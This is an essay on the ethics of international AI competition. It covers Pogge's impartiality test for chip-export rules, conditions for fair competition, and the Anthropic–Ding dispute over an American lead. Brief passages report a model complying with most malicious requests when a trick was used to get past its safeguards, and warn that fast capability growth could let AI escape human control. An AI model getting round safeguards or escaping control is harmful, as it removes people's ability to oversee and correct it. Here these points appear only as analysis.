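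The test is deliberately weak. It applies only when all three conditions point the same way, so that even people who disagree about equality can accept it. Pogge describes it as a weak version of the *Pigou–Dalton principle*, which economists use to favour more equal distributions. He says rule-makers who fail the test can't credibly claim to have given the losers' interests the same weight as the winners'.

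This example compares two hypothetical international rules for selling advanced AI chips. Under an open rule, any buyer who passes a security check can order them. Under a home-first rule, suppliers must serve buyers in chip-making countries before anyone else. The incomes below are invented annual figures per person and include the value of services such as AI diagnosis in clinics.

| | People affected | Income under open rule | Income under home-first rule |
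|---|---|---|---|
| Countries that only buy chips | 300 million | $3,300 | $3,000 |
| Countries that make chips | 50 million | $50,000 | $50,200 |

People in the buying countries do better under the open rule. There are more of them, and even under that rule they have only $3,300 each, while people in the chip-making countries would have $50,200 each under the rule that is better for them. The choice of rule also makes a difference of $300 to each person in the buying countries, compared with $200 to each person in the chip-making countries. The test therefore selects the open rule.

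If the last figure in the table were $50,400 instead of $50,200, the choice would make a difference of $400 to each person in the chip-making countries. People in the buying countries would then no longer be the more affected group, and the test would support neither rule. The open rule would still gain one group $90 billion and lose the other $20 billion, so a different principle might favour it.

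The test's failure to select a rule also depends on counting in dollars. As a share of income, the choice is worth 10 per cent to people in the buying countries and less than 1 per cent to people in the chip-making ones, so the test selects the open rule again. Pogge acknowledges that someone has to decide which interests count and how to add them up, and wants public debate to settle this. Until it does, he expects each politician to choose a method conscientiously, explain it openly and use it every time. A government that counted dollars for chips and shares of income for farm subsidies would fail that standard.

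He also thinks the test should apply to whole systems of rules, since a country that loses from a rule on chips might gain from a rule on medicines. The test does not forbid security restrictions. If the open rule would help criminals get chips, the harm they would do belongs in the calculation, including the harm to people in the buying countries, who may be less able to defend themselves.

### Steinhoff's objections

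In *Against Pogge's 'Cosmopolitanism'*, the philosopher Uwe Steinhoff makes five objections to the demand that rule-makers be impartial. The one closest to ordinary politics is that voters may vote for parties that promote their interests. He says that there are limits to this, but that voting is not like sitting on a jury.

He is right about voters, and Pogge asks too much of them. A pensioner who votes for higher pensions has one vote among millions, and younger people can vote the other way. Pogge accepts that the same could work in principle for governments in a world of democratic states. If Brazil's negotiator speaks for Brazilians and Kenya's speaks for Kenyans, everyone's interests get a hearing. But governments, unlike voters, have very unequal bargaining power. Pogge thinks one American billionaire can influence international rules far more than a million poor people in Niger or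 Haiti. So the comparison with voters excuses a negotiator only to the extent that the people affected have negotiators who are strong enough to refuse a bad deal.

Steinhoff's strongest example is a mother taking part in an international vote on three children's health care systems. Two would save slightly more children than the third, but only the third would save her own child. If she may save her own child from drowning instead of two others, Steinhoff sees hardly any difference between saving the child by swimming and by voting.

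This shows that exclusion has exceptions, because it would be inhuman to expect her to vote for her child's death. But the example is persuasive partly because she is one voter among many. If she were an official who chose the system alone, the parents of the children who died would have a complaint against her that they wouldn't have against a swimmer, since she held her power on behalf of their children too. The example also involves a life and the bond between parent and child. At most, it suggests that a government may refuse a treaty that would leave its people defenceless, not that it may write a technical standard to win its companies a larger market share.

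A related objection concerns a mother on the jury at her own son's trial. Steinhoff thinks she can't switch her partiality "on and off like a bedside lamp", and that she may work harder than usual to bring out the evidence in his favour. Courts try to keep relatives off juries, but he replies that this may be partly to spare them the dilemma. That may be true, but if she got her son acquitted against the evidence, his victim could reasonably demand a new trial without blaming her. Similarly, sympathy for an official torn between her country and her role doesn't make the resulting rule acceptable.

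Steinhoff also objects that taking everyone's interests equally seriously can lead to terrible laws. He imagines a law that permits some lesser forms of sexual abuse and pays the victims compensation. The law would make both most citizens and would-be abusers moderately happy, whereas without it most citizens would be very happy and would-be abusers miserable. He argues that someone who cared equally about everybody's happiness would have to vote for this law, and that equal concern must therefore be wrong.

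The example refutes a crude version of equality that counts every desire. Pogge leaves open which interests count, so the example doesn't refute him, but it shows that we can't use his test until we decide which ones do. In the chip example, a ransomware gang would also do better under the open rule, but its profits should not count in the rule's favour.

Steinhoff's remaining objection is about the word "impartial". A judge can be impartial while caring less about a murderer's fate than about an innocent person's, as long as she applies the law consistently and doesn't prefer white defendants to black ones. The objection succeeds against any demand for equal concern in every respect, but Pogge's argument needs only the judge's kind of impartiality. Rule-makers may treat a country differently because it has used AI to attack hospitals, provided that they would treat their own country the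 same way if it had done so, but not merely because it isn't theirs.

Pogge also argues for his conclusion without relying on public roles. He says nobody may take greater risks when driving drunk abroad just because only foreigners are in danger. Steinhoff answers with a driver who loses control of her car through no fault of her own and must hit either her daughter or a stranger's child. Surely she may spare her daughter. But she can't avoid hitting someone, whereas the drunk driver could have stayed sober. Governments negotiating a treaty are more like the drunk driver, because they can usually choose a different draft.

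### Risse on what counts as harm

Pogge also argues more broadly that rich countries harm the world's poor by imposing unjust international rules on them. To harm people is to make them worse off, and Risse asks what the poor are supposed to be worse off than. He considers three *baselines*, or standards of comparison.

Compared with the past, the first of Risse's three baselines, the poor have done well. In 1820, about 75 per cent of the world's people lived on less than a dollar a day, adjusted for prices. When Risse was writing, slightly more than 20 per cent did. Life expectancy in developing countries rose from 44 to 64 years in the second half of the twentieth century. The second baseline is how the world would have been without European conquest, which nobody can know. The third is an imagined state of nature with a fair distribution of resources. Risse thinks this comparison can show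 that something is wrong, but not who is to blame. He concludes that, as far as anyone can tell, the global order has benefited the poor.

Pogge's reply, *Baselines for Determining Harm*, uses none of the three. He compares how the poor fare with how anyone would fare under a just order, and he sets a low standard for justice, requiring only that the rules secure human rights as far as is reasonably possible. On his figures, the poor would need only about another 1 per cent of the world's income to meet their basic needs. He argues that an order that denies them this income harms them, even if their grandparents had less.

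Pogge supports this with a comparison to American slavery. Someone in 1845 might have pointed out that slaves made up a smaller share of the population, ate better and suffered less brutality than before. Even if all this were true, it would not have weakened a slave's claim to freedom. Risse had already tried to distinguish racial oppression from global poverty, arguing in part that the law assigned black Americans an inferior status. Pogge responds by imagining a form of slavery that anyone could fall into by failing to repay a debt. Such slavery would be just as hard to excuse by pointing to improvements.

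Pogge has the stronger argument about history. A government can't defend a rule by showing that the rule's victims are better off than they used to be, if another rule would have spared them the harm. But Risse's objection means that Pogge has to show that the better alternative would work in practice. This is very hard to do for the whole global order, since there is no other world to compare it with.

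Comparisons are easier to make for a single rule. As Risse notes, researchers can compare a country inside the World Trade Organization with a similar country outside it. They could also track hospitals and universities in a country after a rule on chips takes effect, and compare them with those in a similar country that the rule doesn't cover.

The charge of nepotism doesn't depend on such a baseline. A contracting officer who gives the work to her son wrongs the company with the best bid, even if that company has just had its most profitable year.

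### When the competitor also writes the rules

A government usually can't step aside from a conflict of interest the way a contracting officer can hand a decision to a colleague when the officer's son submits a bid. The United States, for example, is home to companies that design advanced chips, but if it withdrew from negotiating rules about those chips, the negotiations would lose much of their expertise and most of the power to enforce the result.

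Pogge argues that politicians and officials may give considerable priority to their own state's interests, so long as they don't pursue those interests by distorting the rules of the competition. By this standard, a government may subsidise its AI companies if the rules allow subsidies, but it may not press for a definition of a "safe" model chosen because only those companies can meet it.

Competitors also have a selfish reason to want this condition. When rules only reflect who has power, a state that loses power also gets worse rules, which weaken it further. Pogge calls this a death spiral, and thinks that a state which fears one may prefer to fight while it still can. By contrast, a government that loses an election in a stable democracy can accept leaving office because it expects a fair chance to win the next one. Pogge relaxes the duty for states whose rivals exploit their restraint,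 so the condition is most binding when others also follow it.

Pogge also mentions a weaker position, on which the people who shape international rules may give extra weight to their compatriots once those rules reliably secure human rights as far as possible. This would allow some bias in a rule about luxury uses of AI, but not in one that decides whether poor countries can protect their hospitals from attack. The weaker position is easier to accept than strict exclusion, and it still rules out a good deal of favouritism.

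On either view, a rule's details are a better guide than the motives behind it, because a government can nearly always find a public-spirited reason for a rule that suits it. If the November export rule exempts buyers headquartered in America because American regulators can inspect them more easily, then a Malaysian company that agrees to equally thorough inspections should get the same exemption. If the US government refused, it would have to give another reason or admit that it was favouring its own side.

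## What makes a competition over AI fair enough

Pogge allows governments to compete hard for their own people if they don't distort the rules. But a company can obey every rule of a competition that newcomers can't realistically enter, or that mostly harms people who never took part. Whether the company may favour itself therefore depends on how fair the competition is, as well as on its own conduct.

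There is no standard list of conditions for fair competition. The five in this section draw on philosophers who have written about competition in business, politics and universities, and on critics of world trade. A competition should protect outsiders, limit what losers can lose, give newcomers a real chance, give the people it affects a say in the rules, and hold strong competitors to the same rules as weak ones. No real competition fully meets all five, so judging a particular act means asking whether the competition comes close enough to excuse it.

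### What joining a contest permits

Lawyers, executives and politicians often say that their role permits them to do things that would otherwise be wrong. *Ethics for Adversaries*, by the political philosopher Arthur Applbaum (2000), finds most of these defences weak. Applbaum imagines a country called Badland, where people cheat and poison one another for their own gain. In neighbouring Roland, everyone appoints a trustee, and the trustees do the same things on their clients' behalf. The people of Roland are proud of their professional ethics, but their victims are no better off than Badland's. Likewise, strangers whom an executive endangers are no better off because the executive is acting for shareholders.

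Applbaum also points out that political candidates expect their opponents to slander them but don't consent to it. Likewise, most people now expect companies to release powerful models quickly, but few have agreed to bear the risk. Applbaum also distinguishes "If I don't do it, someone else will", which is often true but justifies little, from "if I don't, someone else will do it more viciously". The second claim would justify a good deal, but it is harder to establish, and a developer who relies on it needs evidence about its competitors.

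The defence he finds most promising rests on fair play. People who willingly benefit from a cooperative scheme have a duty to bear their share of its burdens, and under some conditions this may permit others to treat them as the scheme allows. For example, a developer that hires engineers away from its rivals can't complain when a rival does the same. This defence covers only willing participants, so it doesn't excuse harm to a hospital patient who has never heard of either company.

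### Protection for outsiders

In *An Adversarial Ethic for Business*, the philosopher Joseph Heath explains that the case for competition depends heavily on its benefits to outsiders, because competing is usually bad for the competitors. If someone announces a race well in advance, the slower runners start training, so the faster ones have to train too. The most gifted runner still wins, but everyone has given up free time to train. We accept this because spectators see a better race, just as customers pay less when shops compete on price.

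On this account, competition is healthy when the benefits to others outweigh the competitors' losses. Whether it stays healthy depends mainly on which methods the rules allow, since competitors will try to win regardless. In 1994, after Hungary privatised its food industry, paprika producers began grinding old paint into the spice to improve its colour. Much of the paint contained lead. Producers who sold pure paprika were at a disadvantage, and officials eventually had to remove all paprika from the country's shops.

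Under Heath's approach to business ethics, firms may not profit from *market failures*, which are conditions that stop profit-seeking from serving everyone else. Examples include a firm being able to leave other people to bear the harm it causes, as with pollution, and buyers being unable to tell what they are getting. A developer that finds a cheaper way to train a model is competing properly, but one that saves money by skipping a safety test leaves other people to bear the harm from any accident and gives its rivals a reason to skip the test too. Competitors were allowed to harm one another because everyone else would gain, and that justification fails when the competition puts everyone else in danger.

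Baily (2024) disputes part of this theory in *Reconciling Traditional Morality and the Morality of Competition*. Heath thinks that markets exempt people from some everyday moral rules, whereas Baily argues that competitive acts are compatible with those rules. The disagreement makes little difference here, because under both views a company may undercut a rival's prices but may not adulterate paprika with lead.

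Whether outsiders should also share the gains is a harder question. Reglitz's *Fairness to Non Participants* defends theories on which people's equal claims don't depend on belonging to a particular social practice. On such a theory, someone in Chad could have a claim to some of AI's benefits even if Chad had no part in developing it. That may be right, but we don't have to settle it to agree that competitors must not endanger that person.

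### Limits on what losers can lose

*Pitting People Against Each Other* (Hussain 2020) describes a physics department with two junior professors. Each has a 50 per cent chance of a permanent job, and gets it if her own work is good enough. The department then merges the two jobs into one and promises it to whoever does better. Each professor still has a 50 per cent chance, and the department still judges both by their work. But now every paper one publishes reduces the other's chances, and each has a strong reason to ignore what she is doing to her colleague.

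The philosopher Hussain thinks this is a moral defect even if the two remain good friends. It belongs among the fairness conditions because it affects whether competitors may put themselves first, though Hussain doesn't call it unfairness, since neither candidate has an advantage. The defect is serious when a competition controls access to important goods and people can't easily leave. A game of tennis is harmless because it doesn't control access to such goods and players can easily leave.

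This kind of rivalry depends on how a scarce good is allocated as well as on the scarcity itself. If two patients need the only available kidney, a hospital could hold a lottery or make them play tennis for it. Their interests conflict either way, but only the tennis match makes each patient's efforts a threat to the other. Similarly, countries fight over chips partly because of the rules for allocating them, not only because chips are scarce.

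Hussain's article is mostly about citizens of a liberal democracy, who he thinks owe one another solidarity. But he also argues that, because of what all human beings owe each other, no institution that people can't easily leave may ever make them compete for survival or bodily integrity. No country can opt out of a world in which criminals use AI to find flaws in hospital software. If only the winner's allies could get the tools to repair those flaws, countries would be competing for their patients' survival.

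One remedy is to take the vital good out of the competition. Another is to lower the stakes by guaranteeing losers a minimum and limiting what winners get. California's 1960 plan for higher education made the top 12.5 per cent of public high school students eligible for the University of California and the top third eligible for the state's other universities. Any adult resident who could benefit from teaching could attend a community college. Students competed for the best places, but those who missed out could still go to college. Similarly, AI developers could compete to sell the best coding assistant while every hospital received repairs for known flaws. A race for a decisive strategic advantage has no guaranteed minimum for losers and no limit on what winners get.

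Lower stakes might weaken the incentive to innovate. Hussain replies that people also work hard to meet a fixed standard, and that scientific breakthroughs depend on institutions that protect researchers from competitive pressure. He admits that the overall effect on growth is an empirical question. Even a large loss of growth would be easier to accept for hospital security than for chatbots.

Aaron James, another philosopher, proposes a minimum standard of fairness for world trade in *Fairness in Practice* (2012). Countries that trade must protect people from its harms, so that nobody has worse prospects than if their own society had stayed closed to trade. One such protection is unemployment insurance for workers who lose their jobs to imports. James also thinks countries should share the gains from trade equally, after allowing for differences such as population, unless a larger share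 goes to poor countries. His minimum standard is difficult to apply to AI harms such as hacking, because a country can't shut out foreign hackers the way it can shut out foreign goods. It is easier to apply to jobs, since a government could compare what translators earn now with what they would have earned if foreign AI services had never entered the market.

### A real chance to enter

A series of fair deals can produce an unfair competition. The political philosopher John Rawls therefore looked beyond individual deals. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)*, he treated the fair distribution of advantages as "a background matter" for a society's institutions. He called the conditions that keep people's dealings fair over time *background justice*, and he expected those conditions to wear away even if everyone behaved well.

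Suppose ten AI developers start out equal. One builds a slightly better model, earns more, buys more chips and trains an even better model. It then signs contracts for most of the chips due to be made in the next three years. Nobody has cheated, but an eleventh company with a brilliant idea can't get the chips to try it. Rawls thought institutions had to keep correcting for advantages that build up this way, for example through taxes on inheritance. In AI, competition authorities could limit how much of the future chip supply one buyer may reserve.

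A competitor can have a real chance without having an equal one. *Equality, Procedural Justice, and the World Trade Organization* (Chilton and Davis, 2012) points out that a runner with unusual physical gifts doesn't win unfairly. Norway has no complaint if it could have built a frontier AI developer but preferred to spend the money on something else.

Some barriers let newcomers in but keep them in the least profitable part of an industry. *Economic Justice in an Unfair World* (Kapstein and Rosenthal, 2006), a talk by the political economist Ethan Kapstein, describes *tariff escalation*. Rich countries set very low tariffs on cocoa beans from Africa but high ones on chocolate bars, which discouraged Africans from building chocolate factories. AI would have a similar barrier if a country could supply the minerals for chips and the land for data centres but could never get a licence to train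 its own models. Security may sometimes justify such a barrier, but the barrier should then also apply to established companies that present the same risk.

### A say in the rules, and rules that bind the strong

Kapstein argues that every state would want to join an international arrangement that included the states its rules affect, gave them a voice, and left them better off than if they had stayed out. In 2006 he thought the World Trade Organization (WTO) met the first condition, since most countries belonged to it, but failed the second because the United States and the European Union worked as a cartel and settled the main terms between themselves. Europe wanted to sell luxury goods and the United States aircraft. Neither grew tropical crops, so the crops that mattered most to many poor members barely reached the agenda.

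A country can also attend an AI summit without having a say, if the strongest governments agree on a text beforehand and the others can only sign it. The agenda is often the best evidence of who has a say. If talks spend three days on protecting frontier developers' model weights and no time on who compensates foreign victims of an accident, they probably reflect the concerns of countries that have frontier developers.

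Having a say matters even when the results are good. Chilton and Davis compare manipulating a weaker country to punching someone and then paying them. The victim may think the money more than makes up for the pain, but the punch was still wrong. So it is still wrong for a government to dictate AI rules to Kenya, even if it gives Kenya cheap access to its models in return.

Weak countries gain little from rules they can't enforce, even if they have a say in them. The WTO gives every member the same formal right to bring a complaint, but a case can cost up to $1 million. Of 376 complaints, rich countries had filed 239. Developing countries had become less likely to complain than under the looser trade agreement that preceded the WTO, and a larger share of cases targeted them. Many lacked specialist lawyers and feared retaliation from the countries they would accuse.

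Costa Rica's experience was better. In the mid-1990s it challenged American limits on underwear imports, against the advice of its own embassy in Washington. It won, gained respect from the United States and went on to bring other cases. Botswana, which exports a larger share of its output, had never brought a case. Chilton and Davis conclude that giving poor countries lawyers and experience would do more good than giving them extra formal rights. That would help only where a procedure worth using already exists. In AI, a country that suffers from another's recklessness often has nowhere to complain, so it needs both a procedure and help in using it.

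Strong companies can also escape rules by gaming them or by stopping them from being written. Heath thinks managers should obey the spirit of a regulation even when the fine is smaller than the profit from breaking it. He also says companies should not oppose rules that correct market failures, the way oil companies fought the ban on leaded petrol. An AI developer may fairly argue that a proposed safety test measures the wrong thing. But if it has opposed every version of the test and never suggested a better one, it is probably protecting its freedom to pass risks on to other people.

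### Keeping a lead built under unfair rules

Suppose a country's best models are nine months ahead, partly because an unfair rule kept chips from everyone else for three years. The rule no longer applies. May the country keep its lead?

Some of the lead may be fairly earned. If the country is nine months ahead and would have been four months ahead anyway, only five months are in dispute, though nobody could measure this so precisely. A lead is also harder to return than a stolen object. The country could publish its model weights or stop work until others caught up, but either remedy would harm outsiders. Publishing the weights would also give them to ransomware gangs, and stopping work might delay repairs to software that hospitals everywhere use.

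Rawls's idea of background justice suggests correcting the conditions of future competition instead of reversing every past deal. The country could keep its models but give up the advantages it still gets from the old rule. For example, it could release chips it reserved under long contracts, rent computing time at cost to the researchers it shut out, and give their governments more say in the next set of rules.

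This is too lenient if the country wrote the rule to keep harmless rivals out. An athlete who wins by taking steroids doesn't get to keep the medal by promising to stop. Letting a deliberate cheat keep the benefit would also encourage others to cheat. The only good argument for letting such a country keep its lead is that giving it up would harm outsiders. This argument holds only while the harm remains likely, and it doesn't entitle the country to the profits.

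### Rivals that repress their own people

In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls argued that liberal democracies should treat some nonliberal societies as equals. He called these societies *decent*, meaning that they are not aggressive, they respect basic human rights, and their governments consult the people they rule. He thought that *outlaw states*, which refuse to comply with reasonable international law, have no claim to toleration. Many governments are hard to place in either category, such as one that jails journalists and ignores public opinion but keeps its trade treaties.

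Particular complaints are easier to judge. A government that wants chips to track dissidents can't reasonably object if nobody will sell it any. A cancer researcher in the same country can object, because she isn't responsible for her government's crimes. Hussain's limit on competing for survival also protects her patients, whoever governs them. But chips sold to her hospital may end up with the police. A seller who refuses her for that reason should have evidence that this happens, and should supply her if a reliable check could prevent it.

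Repression can also be unfair to competitors. If a developer trains its model on medical records that citizens had no right to withhold, it gains an advantage over developers who had to ask permission. Those developers can object to the advantage without condemning the country's whole political system.

Kapstein gives a practical reason for treating badly governed countries fairly. Their leaders blame the international system for problems they caused themselves, and fairer rules would take away that excuse. He was writing about trade and poverty, but a government could blame foreign chip restrictions for a failing health service in the same way. The name-swapping test applies here, so a restriction justified by repression should also cover allies that repress their people.

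### The realist reply

Realists in international relations think fairness conditions make sense in football and business, where someone can enforce the rules, but no authority can enforce rules on states. Realists call this situation *anarchy*. They argue that a state that relies on rules may lose everything to one that ignores them, and that no government can reasonably ask its people to take that risk. Thomas Hobbes gave the classic version of the argument in 1651, when he wrote that without a common power there is no law, and without law there is no injustice. On this view, the conditions of a fair contest don't apply to competition between states, so states can't breach them.

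Realists have their strongest argument when a country's survival is at stake. If a rival is about to gain the ability to shut down a country's power grid, that country's government need not wait for everyone to agree on fair rules before it acts. Even trade law has an exception for security. But the danger justifies only what is needed to meet it, not a grab for the chatbot market or harm to a third country that poses no threat. The argument is even weaker for companies. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, compete under American law and can take each other to court.

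An excuse is also weaker than a justification. Heath says that pressure from cheating rivals may excuse a manager who cheats too, but it never makes cheating right. Someone with an excuse has still done wrong and should stop when the pressure ends. If a government closes a harmless Malaysian data centre in an emergency, it should let the centre reopen afterwards and pay for the losses.

Anarchy also leaves more room for rules than Hobbes thought. Chilton and Davis cite research finding that trade dispute procedures without binding rulings promote trade as much as procedures with them, apparently because governments care about their reputations. But trade is an easier case than AI. An illegal tariff shows up in customs records, and the country it hurts can still complain afterwards, whereas a secret training run might be discovered too late for other countries to respond. The research therefore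 supports rules on things other countries can observe, such as chip sales, more than it supports rules on secret research.

Kapstein starts from the realist assumption that states bargain for their own interests, and he still concludes in favor of inclusion, voice and mutual benefit. His argument is strongest for states that may one day need the protection of the rules. A state that expected to dominate forever would have less reason to accept it, but few states can count on that.

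Ronzoni (2009), in *The Global Order as a Potential Case of Background Injustice*, applies Rawls's idea to the world as a whole. She argues that the main question is whether dealings between countries have reached the point where they can be justified only under common institutions, rather than whether unjust global institutions already exist. If they have reached that point, the lack of common institutions is a reason to create them. A government that has blocked every attempt to create a fair contest over AI can't use the lack of one as an excuse, even if it is right that none exists.

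### The conditions in use

When a competition fails one condition of fairness, the failure counts most against acts that cause it or take advantage of it, and other attempts to win can still be legitimate. In a market with too few newcomers, for example, a developer may keep hiring researchers, but it has a much weaker case for reserving the remaining chips.

| Condition | What it requires | Why | How a breach shows |
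|---|---|---|---|
| Protection for outsiders | Competitors don't pass serious costs or dangers to people who never joined | Benefits to others are what excuse the harm competitors do to one another | Developers skip safety tests because rivals did, and accident victims get no compensation |
| Limits on losses | Losers keep what they need to survive | People should not have to defeat one another to stay safe | Only the winner's allies can protect their hospitals |
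| A real chance to enter | Capable newcomers can get what they need to compete | Even honest deals can close a market over time | A few buyers reserve most of the chips, or newcomers can get only low-value work |
| A say in the rules | The people affected can change the agenda and the text | Good results don't make up for manipulation | Weaker countries sign a text that stronger ones settled beforehand |
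| Rules that bind the strong | Weak parties can enforce the rules against strong ones | Equal rights are worth little to those who can't afford to use them | Strong parties rarely face complaints, or treat fines as a business cost |

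## Whether a lead would bring what is claimed, and at what risk

Someone can have a good reason for favouring their own side, compete fairly, and still be wrong about what a lead would achieve. An American lead might weaken dictators or make little difference to them, and it might increase or reduce the time available for safety work.

### Anthropic's case for a large lead

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) makes the strongest case for a lead. It describes two versions of 2028, by which time Anthropic expects AI powerful enough to transform the economy. In one version, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and an American breakthrough in 2028 doesn't reach China until 2029 or 2030. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster and selling it more cheaply.

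Anthropic describes a continuing contest over who has the most capable models, who makes the best use of AI at home, whose technology the rest of the world relies on, and who stays politically stable as the economy changes. It considers having the most capable models the most important of these.

One reason to want a lead is to limit repression. Dictators have always needed large numbers of people to watch and arrest everyone else, and Anthropic fears that AI will do this work instead. Chinese security agencies already use facial recognition and biometric data in Xinjiang, and China exports such technology to other authoritarian governments. But a secret police force needs only a model that is good enough for the work. If Chinese models are 12 months behind, the police get the same tools 12 months later, and the value of the delay depends on what other people do in that time.

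A lead could also affect the military balance. According to Anthropic, the Chinese armed forces already use DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, and a government could field a new capability in "weeks, not years". Anthropic's best example is its own Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and combine them into an attack. The company gave selected partners access in April 2026, and Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs that month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese developer had built such a model first, Chinese hackers could have used it before American defenders had anything comparable. So a lead of a few months can be valuable, at least in computer security.

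Anthropic also argues that a clear leader has more room to be careful. When rivals are close behind, companies feel pressure to release models without proper testing, and governments hesitate to regulate. Anthropic adds that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations. In an American government test that used a common trick for getting past safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. These figures are a good reason to worry about a Chinese lead. They may also partly reflect China's position, since a developer that is behind has more reason to skip precautions.

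The remaining argument is that China will agree to better terms on AI safety if the United States is well ahead. That is possible, but China might instead spend more on catching up, and the United States, once ahead, might lose interest in an agreement that limits it.

### Ding's reply

In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, compares Anthropic's position to religious dogma and questions seven of its assumptions. He complains, for example, that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that transformative AI would arrive in 2026 or 2027, but the company now says 2028. This complaint is weak, because AI that arrives in 2027 will have arrived by 2028.

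Ding has a better argument about *diffusion*, the process by which people learn to use a new technology widely and well. He studied more than ten technologies with many uses, such as electricity, and found that they took much longer than a few years to change economies and armies. Electricity took decades to transform armed forces, mainly through communications, transport and logistics rather than spectacular weapons. Even a small team has to reorganise itself around AI, and an army would have far more to reorganise. When three OpenAI engineers built a product without writing any code by hand, they spent every Friday for a time cleaning up the AI's poor work.

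He also doubts that China would win on adoption if its models were nearly as good as American ones. Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the rate of American businesses, although China has strong cloud companies. He found in his research that China is well behind the United States in sharing technology and staff between military and civilian industry.

Ding's other main objection is that two scenarios leave out most of the possibilities. China could keep up in AI without making other countries more repressive. Many Americans once expected the internet to liberate China, Russia and Iran, and it didn't. Ding thinks expecting Chinese technology to turn free countries into dictatorships would repeat that mistake. The world also doesn't divide neatly into American and Chinese systems. Perplexity, an American company, has let its subscribers use a model made by Moonshot, a Chinese company.

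Ding's history is a good guide to drones and factories, which need supply chains, trained people and new ways of working, but a worse one to hacking, where the Firefox developers put a new model to use within weeks. He accepts that Anthropic's worry about a Chinese Mythos has "some validity", because Chinese rules may require developers to report software flaws to the government. A commenter on the article objected that Ding barely considers the possibility of AI speeding up its own development. Ding does mention it, but his historical cases offer little evidence about it, because technologies like electricity could not do research to improve themselves.

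### How large the lead is

Amodei has warned that a Chinese lead would put China in a position to dominate democracies militarily. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks what kind of lead is meant, since one country could have the best model for mathematics while another had more robots in its factories. In his view, a lead matters when it changes what one side can do to the other, not when it only puts a country one place higher on a leaderboard. China would have a serious advantage, for example, if its systems could attack American infrastructure in ways that American systems could neither detect nor repair.

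Most published estimates don't measure anything so specific. Raschka's figure of 93 days, for example, comes from general test scores. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap at around 3 per cent in October and called it the lowest on record. Yet *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, reports that the gap on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' preferences, fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. The 3 per cent and 1.7 per cent figures must come from different measures.

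Percentages also become misleading when a test gets too easy. Abiri reports that on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the American lead fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 during 2024. Some of that was real progress by Chinese developers. But two students with nearly full marks on an exam may still differ greatly in ability, and the same is true of models.

Reports also disagree on whether China is catching up. In September, the Associated Press (2026) reported in *As the world debates the risks of AI* that China was closing the gap. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens*, gave greater efficiency as one reason. US federal agencies had accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but analysts said this was not the only explanation for the progress. By late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned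 that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind.

None of these estimates reaches 12 months. The United States would have to quadruple a 93-day lead to reach even the bottom of Anthropic's target range. A lead in months can also depend on what the leader does. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) distinguish the capabilities China develops itself from those it gets from the United States, for example through distillation or smuggled chips. If much of China's progress comes from American models, slower American progress would slow China too.

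### Four assumptions behind racing

Wanting a lead is different from racing. In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that a country races if its main aim in developing AI is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before anyone else. They find four assumptions behind the case for doing so:

1. Developers can build AGI soon.
2. Whoever controls AGI while competitors don't will gain a decisive strategic advantage.
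3. A country's security and prosperity depend on who gains that advantage.
4. Some other country is racing too, or probably will.

The assumption that AGI could come soon is the best supported. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Matthew Rendall with the same two philosophers, cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, who estimated an even chance that AI could outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. By October 2026, when Rendall and his co-authors were writing, many people expected AGI within ten years, and AI agents already had a crucial role in AI engineering. Forecasts can be wrong, but a government would be reckless to plan as if AGI were impossible.

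The claim that a lead would bring decisive advantage is harder to accept. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* explains the reasoning behind it. Once AI can do most AI research, the country with the best models also has the best researchers, so its models improve faster and its lead keeps growing. It can then use them to develop weapons that nobody else can resist.

A lead that stays the same length in months can matter more as AI progress speeds up. If one country is three months ahead and capability on some scale doubles every six months, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If AI research speeds up until capability doubles every month, the same three months make the leader eight times as capable. These rates are invented, but they show why a small lead can alarm people who expect progress to accelerate sharply, even though it looks harmless to those who expect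 steady progress.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons to doubt that the leader could get far enough ahead. Catching up is usually easier than going first, and a rival can distil the leader's models or steal them. AI companies' security is generally thought to be at two or three on a scale of one to five, where five means being able to keep out a determined and well-resourced government. A rival that saw itself falling hopelessly behind might also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. Even with a large enough lead, a government might be unable to use it, because the faster an explosion in capability happens, the more likely people are to lose control of the AI.

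Finding more efficient methods takes many experiments, which need chips, so Anthropic expects the side with more chips to find more of these methods and pull further ahead. That may well be true of research, but having more chips doesn't prevent theft or bombing. On present evidence, a decisive advantage is possible, but a government can't count on it.

The assumption that security depends on who wins is sound if the winner could become all-powerful, since any rival country would then be in danger. Otherwise, losing is much less frightening, because other countries could catch up later and resist the leader together. Bauschard points out that Amodei warns that advanced AI may escape human control, yet treats the same systems as obedient tools of the Chinese state when he discusses China. If nobody can control them, it matters less which country built them.

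### Whether China is racing

In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that no race to AGI was under way. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and developers published the weights of many frontier models. A country would be unlikely to let its best models be given away if it believed the winner would rule the world.

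Rendall and his co-authors reached a similar view in October 2026. They saw less secrecy and weaker controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race. They also saw no clear sign in China's public statements or conduct that it was trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". American policy doesn't look like an all-out race either, since the US government has allowed Nvidia to sell some powerful chips to China.

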